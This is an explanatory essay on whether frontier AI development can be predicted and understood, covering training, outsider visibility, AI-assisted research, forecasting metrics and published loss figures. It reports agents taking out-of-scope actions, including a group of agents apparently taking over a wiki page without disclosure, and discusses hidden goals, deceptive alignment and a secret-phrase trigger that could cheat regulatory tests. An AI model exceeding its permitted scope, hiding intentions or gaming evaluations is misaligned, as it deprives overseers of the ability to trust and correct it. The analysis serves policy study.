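# Predictable and comprehensible AI development as goals for global action

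## How frontier AI is developed and who can see it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software and operate a computer, whereas earlier AI systems each did a single job. By early 2026, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI for work and study, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Very few organisations can build a frontier model, and outsiders see little of the work while it is going on.

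Predictable and comprehensible development are two proposed aims for international policy that respond to this situation. Development is predictable when a named group can forecast its course, with stated accuracy, early enough to act on the forecast. It is comprehensible when a named group can understand it well enough to answer the questions the group's decisions depend on. The two aims come from separate debates about forecasting technology, regulating companies, explaining what goes on inside neural networks, and arms control, and no single doctrine joins them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) touched on both when it argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and that regulators therefore need registration and reporting rules to see into the development process. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) extended the point to the public,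 arguing that people everywhere "need to understand the likely future trajectory of frontier AI" if they are to have a say in it.

Frontier developers are the companies or state projects that train frontier models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are among the leading Chinese developers. The US and Chinese governments have authority over the companies in their countries, and California and the European Union have laws aimed specifically at the most capable models. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models built by others. International bodies are less directly involved. The UN and the OECD, for example, nominated experts to the panel that advises on the *International AI Safety Report*, which relies largely on published evidence.

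### From compute to a released model

Programmers write ordinary software line by line. To make a frontier model, they instead write a program that adjusts a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected calculating units. The program changes the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, until the network's outputs improve.

Developing frontier AI starts with compute, which means either the computation used to train or run AI or the chips that supply it. The chips, data and specialised staff for a leading system now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, breaks the growth of compute into three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms cut the computation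 needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", though it cautions that every factor is uncertain. Meanwhile, engineers and data workers collect text, images and audio from across the internet, delete duplicates and filter out harmful material.

In pretraining, the first training stage, the model learns to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The program repeats this step over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Engineers track the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great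 deal of information but does not reliably follow instructions.

In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the results, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human raters, from an automatic check (does the program run, is the sum right) or from another AI that compares the model's behaviour with a written specification. Reinforcement learning also teaches "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains in capability came mostly from larger models and longer pretraining, but recent gains have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation at the time of use. An outsider who knows only the size of the pretraining run therefore knows less about the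 finished model than before.

Developers alternate training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Some tests measure usefulness, and others check for dangerous abilities, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. Staff use the model inside the company, often with software that lets it run code, use the web and work for hours as an agent. The company may then release it to the public. Customers use a closed model through the company's servers, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall them. These stages overlap, and developers keep modifying a system long after its release.

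### What staff, regulators and the public can see

What people can normally see depends on where they stand, with some variation between countries and companies:

| Stage | Company staff | Regulator | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and data | Chip orders, budgets, the full dataset | Company filings, building and power permits | Data centres, announced spending; rarely the dataset |
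| Pretraining | Loss, faults, the purpose of the run | Little while the run lasts | Nothing until an announcement |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, rewards, the model's reasoning | Little while the run lasts | Nothing until an announcement |
| Testing | All results | Results the developer submits; more where a government runs its own tests | A published summary |
| Use inside the company | Daily use, logs, incidents | Partial reports, where a law reaches internal use | Company posts and leaks |
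| Public release | Weights, usage records | Legally required documents, the product | The product; the weights too, if open |

Data centres are the hardest part of AI development to hide, because they need land and electricity and people living nearby notice them. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means roughly "We must not be scared by Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI", cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their area, and adds that this opposition has already led to cancelled projects. But people who can see a data centre still cannot tell what its chips are doing, since the same chips can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

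Reinforcement learning leaves an unusually informative record, the chain of thought, which OpenAI chose to hide from users. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), explains that the company hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly for safety. Rewarding a model for good-looking reasoning gives it an incentive to conceal bad intentions there, and OpenAI expected that showing the reasoning in a product would eventually create pressure to train it this way. The company also wanted to stop competitors from training their models on the reasoning. Hiding it helped staff understand the model but kept the same evidence from the public, which complicates the goal of making AI comprehensible to everyone at once.

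Outsiders also usually have no say in whether a training run goes ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. For now, OpenAI treats full safety cases, the rigorous, evidence-based arguments used in other safety-critical industries, as an aspiration.

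Outsiders know least about the models that companies use internally, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found. The risk framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May in response to Californian and European law covers the models it has released, but covers internal models only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model might get around oversight. Yet the internal models can be more capable. One of them solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*. The public learns of such results when the company chooses to announce them, but bad news may come out in other ways. Fortune (2026) reported that evidence had emerged in early September 2026 of a group of OpenAI's agents taking over a German wiki page, and of the company failing to disclose it.

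Some of this secrecy is justified, because companies have trade secrets to protect and details of safeguards can help people who want to defeat them. One way around this is to use embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer, who can examine what the company will not publish. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced such arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, covering alignment (whether models try to do what people intend), safeguards and monitoring. This is a pilot that OpenAI itself set up.

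### "Grown more than designed"

Even with full access, outsiders would not fully understand frontier AI, because the developers' own staff do not. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". A frontier model is roughly the product of one simple optimisation step repeated using an enormous amount of compute. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside the model, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but nobody can fully explain how the whole model produces its behaviour. Pachocki writes that large training runs "are experiments, and we are sometimes surprised by their results", and those results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

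Pachocki says that current algorithms improve skills that are easy to measure faster than skills that are hard to measure, so test scores give a lopsided picture of a model's abilities. Once a model surpasses people on many tasks, it also becomes difficult to establish exactly how capable it is. Most importantly, he says, the field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, which would explain how a model will behave in situations unlike those in its training. His example is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but still took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what training had taught them in other settings. Knowing the rules used in training was not enough to predict which of them would carry over.

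Pachocki has an unusually good view of the runs, and his testimony allows that some things about AI are predictable. He argues that models have kept becoming more intelligent over several years as developers trained them on larger computers, and his colleagues do make testable predictions. On his account, the general direction of progress could be quite foreseeable even though the abilities and behaviour of the next model are not.

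The commentary on Huxiu rejects the growth metaphor. It argues that people choose the data, the loss function and the optimiser, and control the switch, so talk of growth shifts responsibility away from them. It also accuses Pachocki of presenting what is not yet known as unknowable in principle. The point about responsibility is a good one, and Pachocki's own essay supports it. He writes that OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics research but has given priority to automating AI research instead. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary that borrows the essay's title, reads the same passage as proof that companies can steer which abilities develop. But developers can make all these choices and still not know what the model will do, and that uncertainty is enough to justify the word "experiment". The charge about unknowability is weaker, since Pachocki says only that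 a theory of generalisation is unlikely to arrive soon without the help of more powerful AI.

### AI that helps to build AI

Recursive self-improvement broadly means AI systems speeding up the development of their successors. Anthropic uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its successor by itself, and says that AI has not reached that point. AI systems do, however, already help with development routinely. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

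By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. These figures measure running time rather than useful output. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

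This could make progress much faster, the argument goes, because better AI speeds up research and the research yields better AI. Genewein and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth that this feedback loop might produce. In exponential growth, the growth rate is constant, so each doubling takes as long as the last. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the quantity. For example, if a quantity x grows at a speed proportional to x², each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the formula reaches infinity in a finite time. No real process does that, and bottlenecks normally bend such a curve into an S-shape. Genewein and colleagues stress that nobody knows where the bend would come for automated AI research.

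Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, holds that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Some of these bottlenecks are already visible. Anthropic found that human review of code became a constraint once engineers were producing far more of it. OpenAI names compute as another constraint.

The review bottleneck also shows why faster development may be harder to follow. A company can wait for its engineers to read everything, which gives up some of the speed, or it can let AI do more of the checking. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they are merged. Looking back, the company estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. This helps, but it means that AI is checking AI's work, and fewer people may have read any given part of the system. One Anthropic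 employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". At OpenAI, researchers ask their colleagues for technical help less often because agents now solve many of the problems, and one team has stopped holding help sessions. This saves time, but people also learn how a system works through such conversations.

Outsiders also can't see how far AI companies have progressed toward recursive self-improvement, because the figures that would show it exist only inside the companies. OpenAI has called for a requirement that it and its competitors publicly track this progress. It acknowledges that easy measures, such as the amount of code, have an uncertain relationship to research progress, and that better ones, such as how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them, are difficult to develop and validate.

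## What it means for AI development to be predictable

Staff at frontier developers can forecast AI progress from evidence that nobody outside the companies has, so it makes little sense to call AI development predictable without saying for whom. A claim about predictability has five parts:

1. what someone is forecasting
2. who makes the forecast
3. what information the forecaster has
4. how far ahead the forecast reaches
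5. how accurate it proves to be

Whether AI development is predictable depends on what is being predicted. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers can forecast a model's loss very well from its size, data and training compute, but can't tell in advance which specific skills it will have. One example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion weights got 8% right, and the version with 175 billion got 80%.

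A forecast needs to reach far enough ahead for people to act on it. A week's warning of a dangerous capability is enough for a company to delay a release, but not for a parliament that takes two years to pass a law.

### What people might want to forecast

Debates about whether AI is predictable often mix up at least six different targets:

| Target | Example of a question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
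| Inputs | How many AI chips will a company run in two years? | Companies keep plans secret and budgets change |
| Capabilities | Will next year's best model be able to design a vaccine? | Particular skills can jump while average scores rise steadily |
| Dates | In what year will AI do most office work? | People disagree about what counts, and small errors about pace add up |
| One model's behaviour | How often will this model lie about its work? | Users create situations that testers never tried |
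| Social effects | How many translators will lose their jobs by 2030? | Employers, customers and laws matter as well as AI |
| Rules | Will developers need a licence to train a model in 2028? | Legislators can change their minds |

An accurate forecast of one aspect of AI development may not help much in forecasting another. Someone who knows exactly how many chips a company will have still has to work out what models it will train, what those models will be able to do and whether anyone will buy them. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict future knowledge. If he was right, this would limit forecasts of capabilities more than forecasts of chips.

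The rules for AI are a special case because governments can make them more predictable by announcing them early and sticking to them. Forecasts can also lead to rules that change the predicted outcome. For example, a forecast of job losses will turn out wrong if it leads to a law that prevents them.

### The formal account

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by researchers based mainly in Valencia and Cambridge, defined predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate the "validity" of present and future AI systems. Validity can be any outcome that matters, such as whether an answer is correct or a car arrives safely. Zhou, Casares and colleagues published an expanded version of the paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026.

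The paper's main example is a set of six imaginary self-driving cars with the same average performance of 62.5%. Car A has trouble on winding roads and car B has trouble in fog, so a passenger who checks the map or the weather knows when not to travel. The performance of cars C and D depends on both conditions. The failures of E and F follow no simple pattern in either condition. Most passengers would prefer A to F, although average performance does not distinguish the cars.

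The researchers measure unpredictability, Q, as the smallest average error that any forecaster in a given class can achieve:

Q = min over p̂ in F of E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)]

Here i is the task, s is the AI system and u is the user. V is the outcome being forecast, and v is what actually happens. The forecaster p̂ gives a probability for each possible outcome, and S is a penalty for being wrong. E averages the penalty over the tasks, systems and users in question, and "min over p̂ in F" selects the best forecaster in the class F. A longer version of the formula adds the system's history and a horizon h, which is how far into the future the forecast extends.

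The five parts of the definition all appear here: V is what someone forecasts, F is who forecasts it, the history is their information, h is how far ahead they look, and Q measures their accuracy. The forecasters in F also have limited data, computing power and other resources, so Q depends on them as well as on the AI system. For example, Car C is hard to predict for a forecaster who can use only one factor, but much easier for one who can use two.

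Zhou, Casares and colleagues argue that knowing where a system will fail can be a more practical goal than ensuring it never fails. General-purpose AI has no complete specification to check it against, and nobody can test it on every input. But if people can identify the conditions in which it works, they can limit its use to them. The researchers call these conditions a "validity envelope", defined as the largest set of cases in which average validity stays above one chosen level and forecasting error stays below another.

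One piece of evidence is an experiment that used versions of GPT-3 to tidy up data. A small separate program estimated GPT-3's chance of success on each task and rejected any task where the chance was below 1%. Rejecting these tasks avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Of every 1,000 tasks, GPT-3 would have got about 552 right and 448 wrong. The rejections left about 544 right and 242 wrong, which raised the success rate from 55% to 69% without improving GPT-3.

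This argument is strong when someone loses little by turning down a task. It is weaker when an attacker chooses the task, because a criminal who can predict where a safeguard fails will target that weakness. The researchers acknowledge that their broader claim, that AI developers should put predictability ahead of performance, also needs a limit. An AI can be predictable but still useless, for example if it sends every customer complaint to the wrong department.

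### Calibration and the Brier score

The penalty S in the formula is often the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a model will pass a certain test this year. If the model passes, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% always scores 0.25.

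A single result can't show whether 70% was a good forecast. People need to check calibration across many forecasts. Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and so on. But calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If models pass half of all tests, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict which tests the models will pass. A forecaster who can sort the tests into those with a 90% chance and those with a 10% chance is also calibrated, and gets an average Brier score of 0.09 instead of 0.25, where lower is better.

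The Brier score captures both qualities. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says q, the average score is:

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the forecaster's error. It is zero when q = p, so forecasters do best by giving their honest estimate. The second term comes from chance and remains however good the forecaster is. For a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so even a perfect forecaster can't average less than that. Someone who says 90% will average 0.25, the same as someone who says 50%.

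The Brier score barely penalizes forecasters for ruling out rare disasters, a weakness that matters a lot for AI. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who correctly says 1% will average 0.0099, and one who says it can't happen will average 0.01. Only the first forecast gives anyone a reason to prepare. A good average score on everyday questions is therefore weak evidence that someone can forecast catastrophes.

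### Who forecasts a model's behaviour best

People are often poor at predicting when AI will succeed. Zhou, Casares and colleagues describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which members of the public made forecasts about AI systems, including a parenting chatbot. Their average Brier score was about 0.25, against 0.15 for a calibrated forecaster. They judged the AI as they would judge a person, so they distrusted it after one mistake on an easy question and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question.

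Asking the model to predict its own behaviour doesn't help much either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with how they behaved in nine kinds of test, including tests of flattery, bias and rule-breaking. The models' predictions were less accurate than a simple method that averaged the behaviour of other models, with no input from the model in question. Even that method was only a rough guide, with a correlation of 0.37.

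Separate forecasting programs have done better. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated tasks by how much they demand of 18 abilities and types of knowledge, and rated 15 models on the same scales. A model at level 2 on one ability will probably fail a task that demands level 4, even if it exceeds the task's other demands. A program used these ratings to forecast each model's chance of success. On kinds of task that were new to the program, it gave a randomly chosen success a higher chance than a randomly chosen failure about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models included GPT-4o and o1, which are now well behind the frontier.

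A forecaster may not need to understand the model at all. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes AI forecasters that learned to predict a reasoning model's later behaviour from a single run. They found patterns in its chain of thought that ordinary reading misses. Accurate forecasts of this kind could be very useful to a regulator, but they would not explain the model's behaviour.

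### Four test cases

AI progress can be very fast and still predictable. If AI's ability on some measure doubles every four months, year after year, anyone with the past figures can extend the trend. But speed makes accuracy more important. A regulator that needs two years to act has to plan for six doublings, a 64-fold increase. If the doubling time is really three months, there will be eight doublings, a 256-fold increase, and the regulator will have prepared for only a quarter of that. Slower progress would give the regulator more time to notice the mistake, which is a good reason to want it, but it would not necessarily be easier to forecast.

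**Slow progress with rare leaps.** Suppose that AI barely improves in most years but leaps ahead about once a decade, at random. The best forecast is a 10% chance of a leap each year. This forecast averages an excellent Brier score of 0.09, even though people can predict only how often leaps happen, not when. A government could keep an emergency plan ready, as it would for earthquakes, but it couldn't time a law to take effect just before a leap.

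A sudden jump in what AI can do may still be predictable. Suppose an AI must get all 100 steps of a job right, and mistakes at each step are independent. An AI that is 95% reliable at each step will finish the job 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). At 99% it will finish 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it will finish 90% of the time. Success at the whole job seems to appear suddenly, but someone who had tracked the reliability of the steps could have predicted it. Smooth trends can also mislead, because they can stay regular right up until they change. Ganguli and colleagues compare the general trend in AI to the seasons and specific skills to the daily weather, which is much harder to forecast.

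AI development can be predictable without being safe. Suppose experts agree that a new model will help criminals break into hospital computers, the company releases it anyway, and the attacks follow as forecast. This development was predictable because the warning was accurate and came early enough to act on. Perhaps nobody had the power to stop the release, or perhaps the company expected a competitor to release a similar model if it held back. Forecasts make control easier, but someone still needs the authority and the will to use them. Some control is also possible without a forecast. An emergency stop, for example, can work even if nobody knew what would go wrong, as long as someone notices the problem in time.

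**Progress that only insiders can forecast.** This case is close to the current situation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an older model, has a new model rewrite the replies, and counts how often the new model misbehaves. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Across these and its retrospective forecasts for related models, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7 in 100,000. The worst errors were roughly tenfold, and the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

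OpenAI also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that outside auditors could use. The average error was a factor of 2.44, only somewhat worse than the 1.75 with the company's own recent private conversations. A bigger obstacle for outsiders is that the method requires access to a model before its release, which most people don't have.

In this fourth case, development is predictable only to the company. A company that wanted to share the benefit could publish its forecasts in advance, and outsiders could score them afterwards, even without seeing the data behind them. The company and outsiders would need to agree on the questions first, because otherwise the company could publish only the forecasts it was sure about.

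### Turner's proposal to ban unpredictable models

In a June 2023 blog post, *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner suggested making predictability a legal condition for developing powerful AI. A government would give a developer a range of new prompts, perhaps hundreds. For each one, the developer would have to predict the probabilities that the model gives to the next token, without running the model. After "In the year 2042, humans finally", for instance, the developer might predict that the most likely next word is "unlocked", with a probability of 4%, followed by "achieved", with 1.5%. The average error would have to stay below a fixed limit. Developers could use other AIs to help only if they could predict those AIs to the same standard. Turner also suggested repeating the test at regular points during training.

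He thought that developers would probably need to understand a model deeply to pass. The rule would give companies a financial reason to study their models and build more predictable ones. If a company wanted quick approval because it had only slightly changed an approved model, it would still have to predict the results, which it should be able to do if it understood the change. The rule also wouldn't require governments to settle in advance which dangers AI poses.

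The most obvious problem is that the test is extremely strict. Turner himself doubted that anyone could pass it even for a model with 6.3 million weights, about 28,000 times smaller than the largest GPT-3. One commenter objected that it would outlaw a program for reading handwritten numbers. Turner replied "Good" to the worry that nobody would be able to train a new frontier model for a long time, but he agreed that the test might be too strict, and he wasn't lobbying for it as it stood. He suggested starting with a generous error limit and tightening it over time.

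Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, raised a deeper objection, which he had already made in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*. He saw no reason to expect success on the test prompts to carry over to the situations that matter most. A model might misbehave only when it sees something testers can't produce, such as the factors of a huge number that nobody has managed to factorise. He also thought developers could pass the test without understanding anything important. If a very capable AI had a hidden goal but, for now, imitated internet text almost perfectly, developers could predict its behaviour by becoming very good at predicting internet text, without learning anything about the goal.

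Turner replied that developers couldn't predict the exact probabilities from internet statistics alone, and would eventually have to work out what was happening inside the model. He also suggested asking them to predict the effects of altering the model's internal activity, for which knowing about internet text wouldn't be enough. But he accepted that quite different internal processes might give the same answers to a few hundred prompts. On 26 June 2023 he withdrew his claim that passing the test would be enough to justify releasing a model, though he still saw it as one useful test among several. In March 2024 he stopped endorsing the proposal because he no longer believed in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training while secretly pursuing other goals.

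Other commenters looked for ways to cheat the test. A developer could train a model to give dull, predictable answers unless the prompt began with a secret phrase, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. Turner found this worrying. Another commenter noticed that a developer would pass the test if they could reliably predict that a model would cause harm. Turner agreed and said the test was meant to cover only predictability. A political objection was that all the major nuclear powers would have to accept the ban, because a country that gave up powerful AI alone could fall behind the others.

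Turner's test is best seen as a test of understanding. People taking it must predict a model's next token very accurately without running the model, and they can't use AI helpers whose behavior they can't predict themselves. Officials who want to predict AI, by contrast, need to know what a model will do over hours of work with real users. They have no reason to refuse help from trained forecasting programs or OpenAI's simulations, both of which Turner's rules would exclude.

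Alan Chan, of the research organisation GovAI, proposed a milder version in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*. A developer would first test its model in the usual way. A regulator would then describe a new set of tests and ask the developer to predict, yes or no, whether the model would succeed at each one. If the predictions were poor, the regulator could demand more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

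Chan treats accuracy close to 50% as a sign of poor understanding, but this only makes sense if the model passes about half the tests. If it fails nine out of ten, a developer can be right 90% of the time by always predicting failure. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute, which would avoid this problem. He warns that harsh penalties for underestimating a model would encourage developers to exaggerate its abilities, and suggests that regulators could also grade the reasoning behind the predictions. Nobody may be able to predict test results well, in which case the regulator would learn little about any particular developer from the exercise and might do better to run more tests.

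## How well AI progress has been forecast

Researchers can forecast a new model's loss more accurately than anything else about AI progress. Their forecasts of test scores are less reliable, and they have been worst at predicting when AI will gain a new ability.

### Scaling laws

To measure loss, engineers show a model text it did not see in training and record p, the probability it gave each token that actually came next. The loss on that token is −ln(p), and the model's loss is the average over the tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave 100% would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss.

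A scaling law relates loss to training compute:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can be sure what a writer will put next. The rest of the loss, A × C^(−α), shrinks as compute grows. A sets its size and α sets how fast it shrinks. Researchers train several small models, measure their losses and find the values of E, A and α that fit best. They can then use the formula to predict the loss of a much larger model from its compute.

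In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues used a simpler formula without E and found that α was about 0.05. At that value, the loss falls very regularly but slowly as compute grows. Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much.

OpenAI used a scaling law to forecast GPT-4's loss. According to its March 2023 technical report, staff fitted the scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Soon after GPT-4's training run began, they accurately predicted its final loss on the company's own code. They also tried to predict how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems. This worked for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

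Forecasts of loss can miss large changes in specific skills because loss is an average over every token. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard sum. If a model raises the probability it gives the correct answer from 1% to 90%, its overall loss falls by only 0.00045. The trend in a skill can also reverse. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on a test called hindsight neglect, which checks whether a model judges a bet by the odds rather than by how it turned out, but GPT-4 did very well.

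A scaling law also holds only for a particular way of training. The 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models* extended the formula to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving every few months, with a margin of error from about 2 to 22 months. A year of better algorithms would reduce the compute needed by about 98% if the halving time was 2 months, but by only about a third if it was 22 months.

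Outsiders often don't know the training compute, C, either. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. People tend to assume higher figures, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures. Even a correct scaling law would have given the wrong loss if someone had used the usual guess for C.

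### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models for the first time. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that these figures are the key to understanding progress in AI. Pachocki thinks techniques like reinforcement learning mostly make use of intelligence that comes from pretraining. He describes pretraining as building a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space by giving likely words short codes.

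The losses fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, an article in the Chinese trade press, lists what Pachocki associates with each level:

| Loss | What models could do |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Hold a fluent conversation |
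| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Reason usefully in a chain of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Transform work in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solve mathematics problems that had been open for years |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | Unknown |

If the loss figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 predicted the test data about as well as a model that gave every correct token a probability of 37%. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a probability of 47%.

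OpenAI matched abilities to losses only after the models existed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but people don't yet have tests that could assess them. Nobody could give this forecast a Brier score, because it doesn't specify what would count as a miss.

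Forecasting is also difficult because nobody knows E, the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.8 to 0.7. If E is 0.2, the avoidable part of the loss has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5, a reduction of a sixth. If E is 0.6, it has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, a reduction of half. Pachocki warns that small improvements near the limit could bring very large gains in intelligence, but forecasters can't tell how near the limit is without knowing E.

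Even for the loss, it was hard to forecast when it would reach a given level. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast. A forecaster extending the old line in February would have expected a fall of less than 0.02 by November, while the new line gives almost 0.12. Even accurate scaling laws don't predict dates on their own, because they give the loss for a chosen amount of compute and a chosen method. A forecaster also needs to know what companies will spend and what their researchers will discover.

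People disagree about why the loss suddenly fell faster. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the fast decline could end once OpenAI has caught up. gw presents this as the default explanation but does not claim that it is proven.

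The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement is misleading because OpenAI tests its models on code, and newer models train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. He adds that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which may distort comparisons between the two.

According to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, which makes a pure measurement error at OpenAI less likely. METR's estimate of the change at OpenAI is quite uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that the loss is falling four to ten times as fast as before, depending on how one fits the trend. Puzzlingly, two broad indexes of what models can do show no matching acceleration at that time.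 METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so the loss can fall quickly while abilities barely grow, or the reverse.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards, in reinforcement learning.

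Anthropic has a capability index that combines results from hundreds of tests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Of GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, but it scores 12 points less than o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost equal losses, but score 130, 133 and 140. Someone who predicted ability from loss alone would have rated o1 the same as GPT-4o and picked GPT-4.5 as the strongest model in the table.

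Such indexes use item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a number a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that the model answers correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

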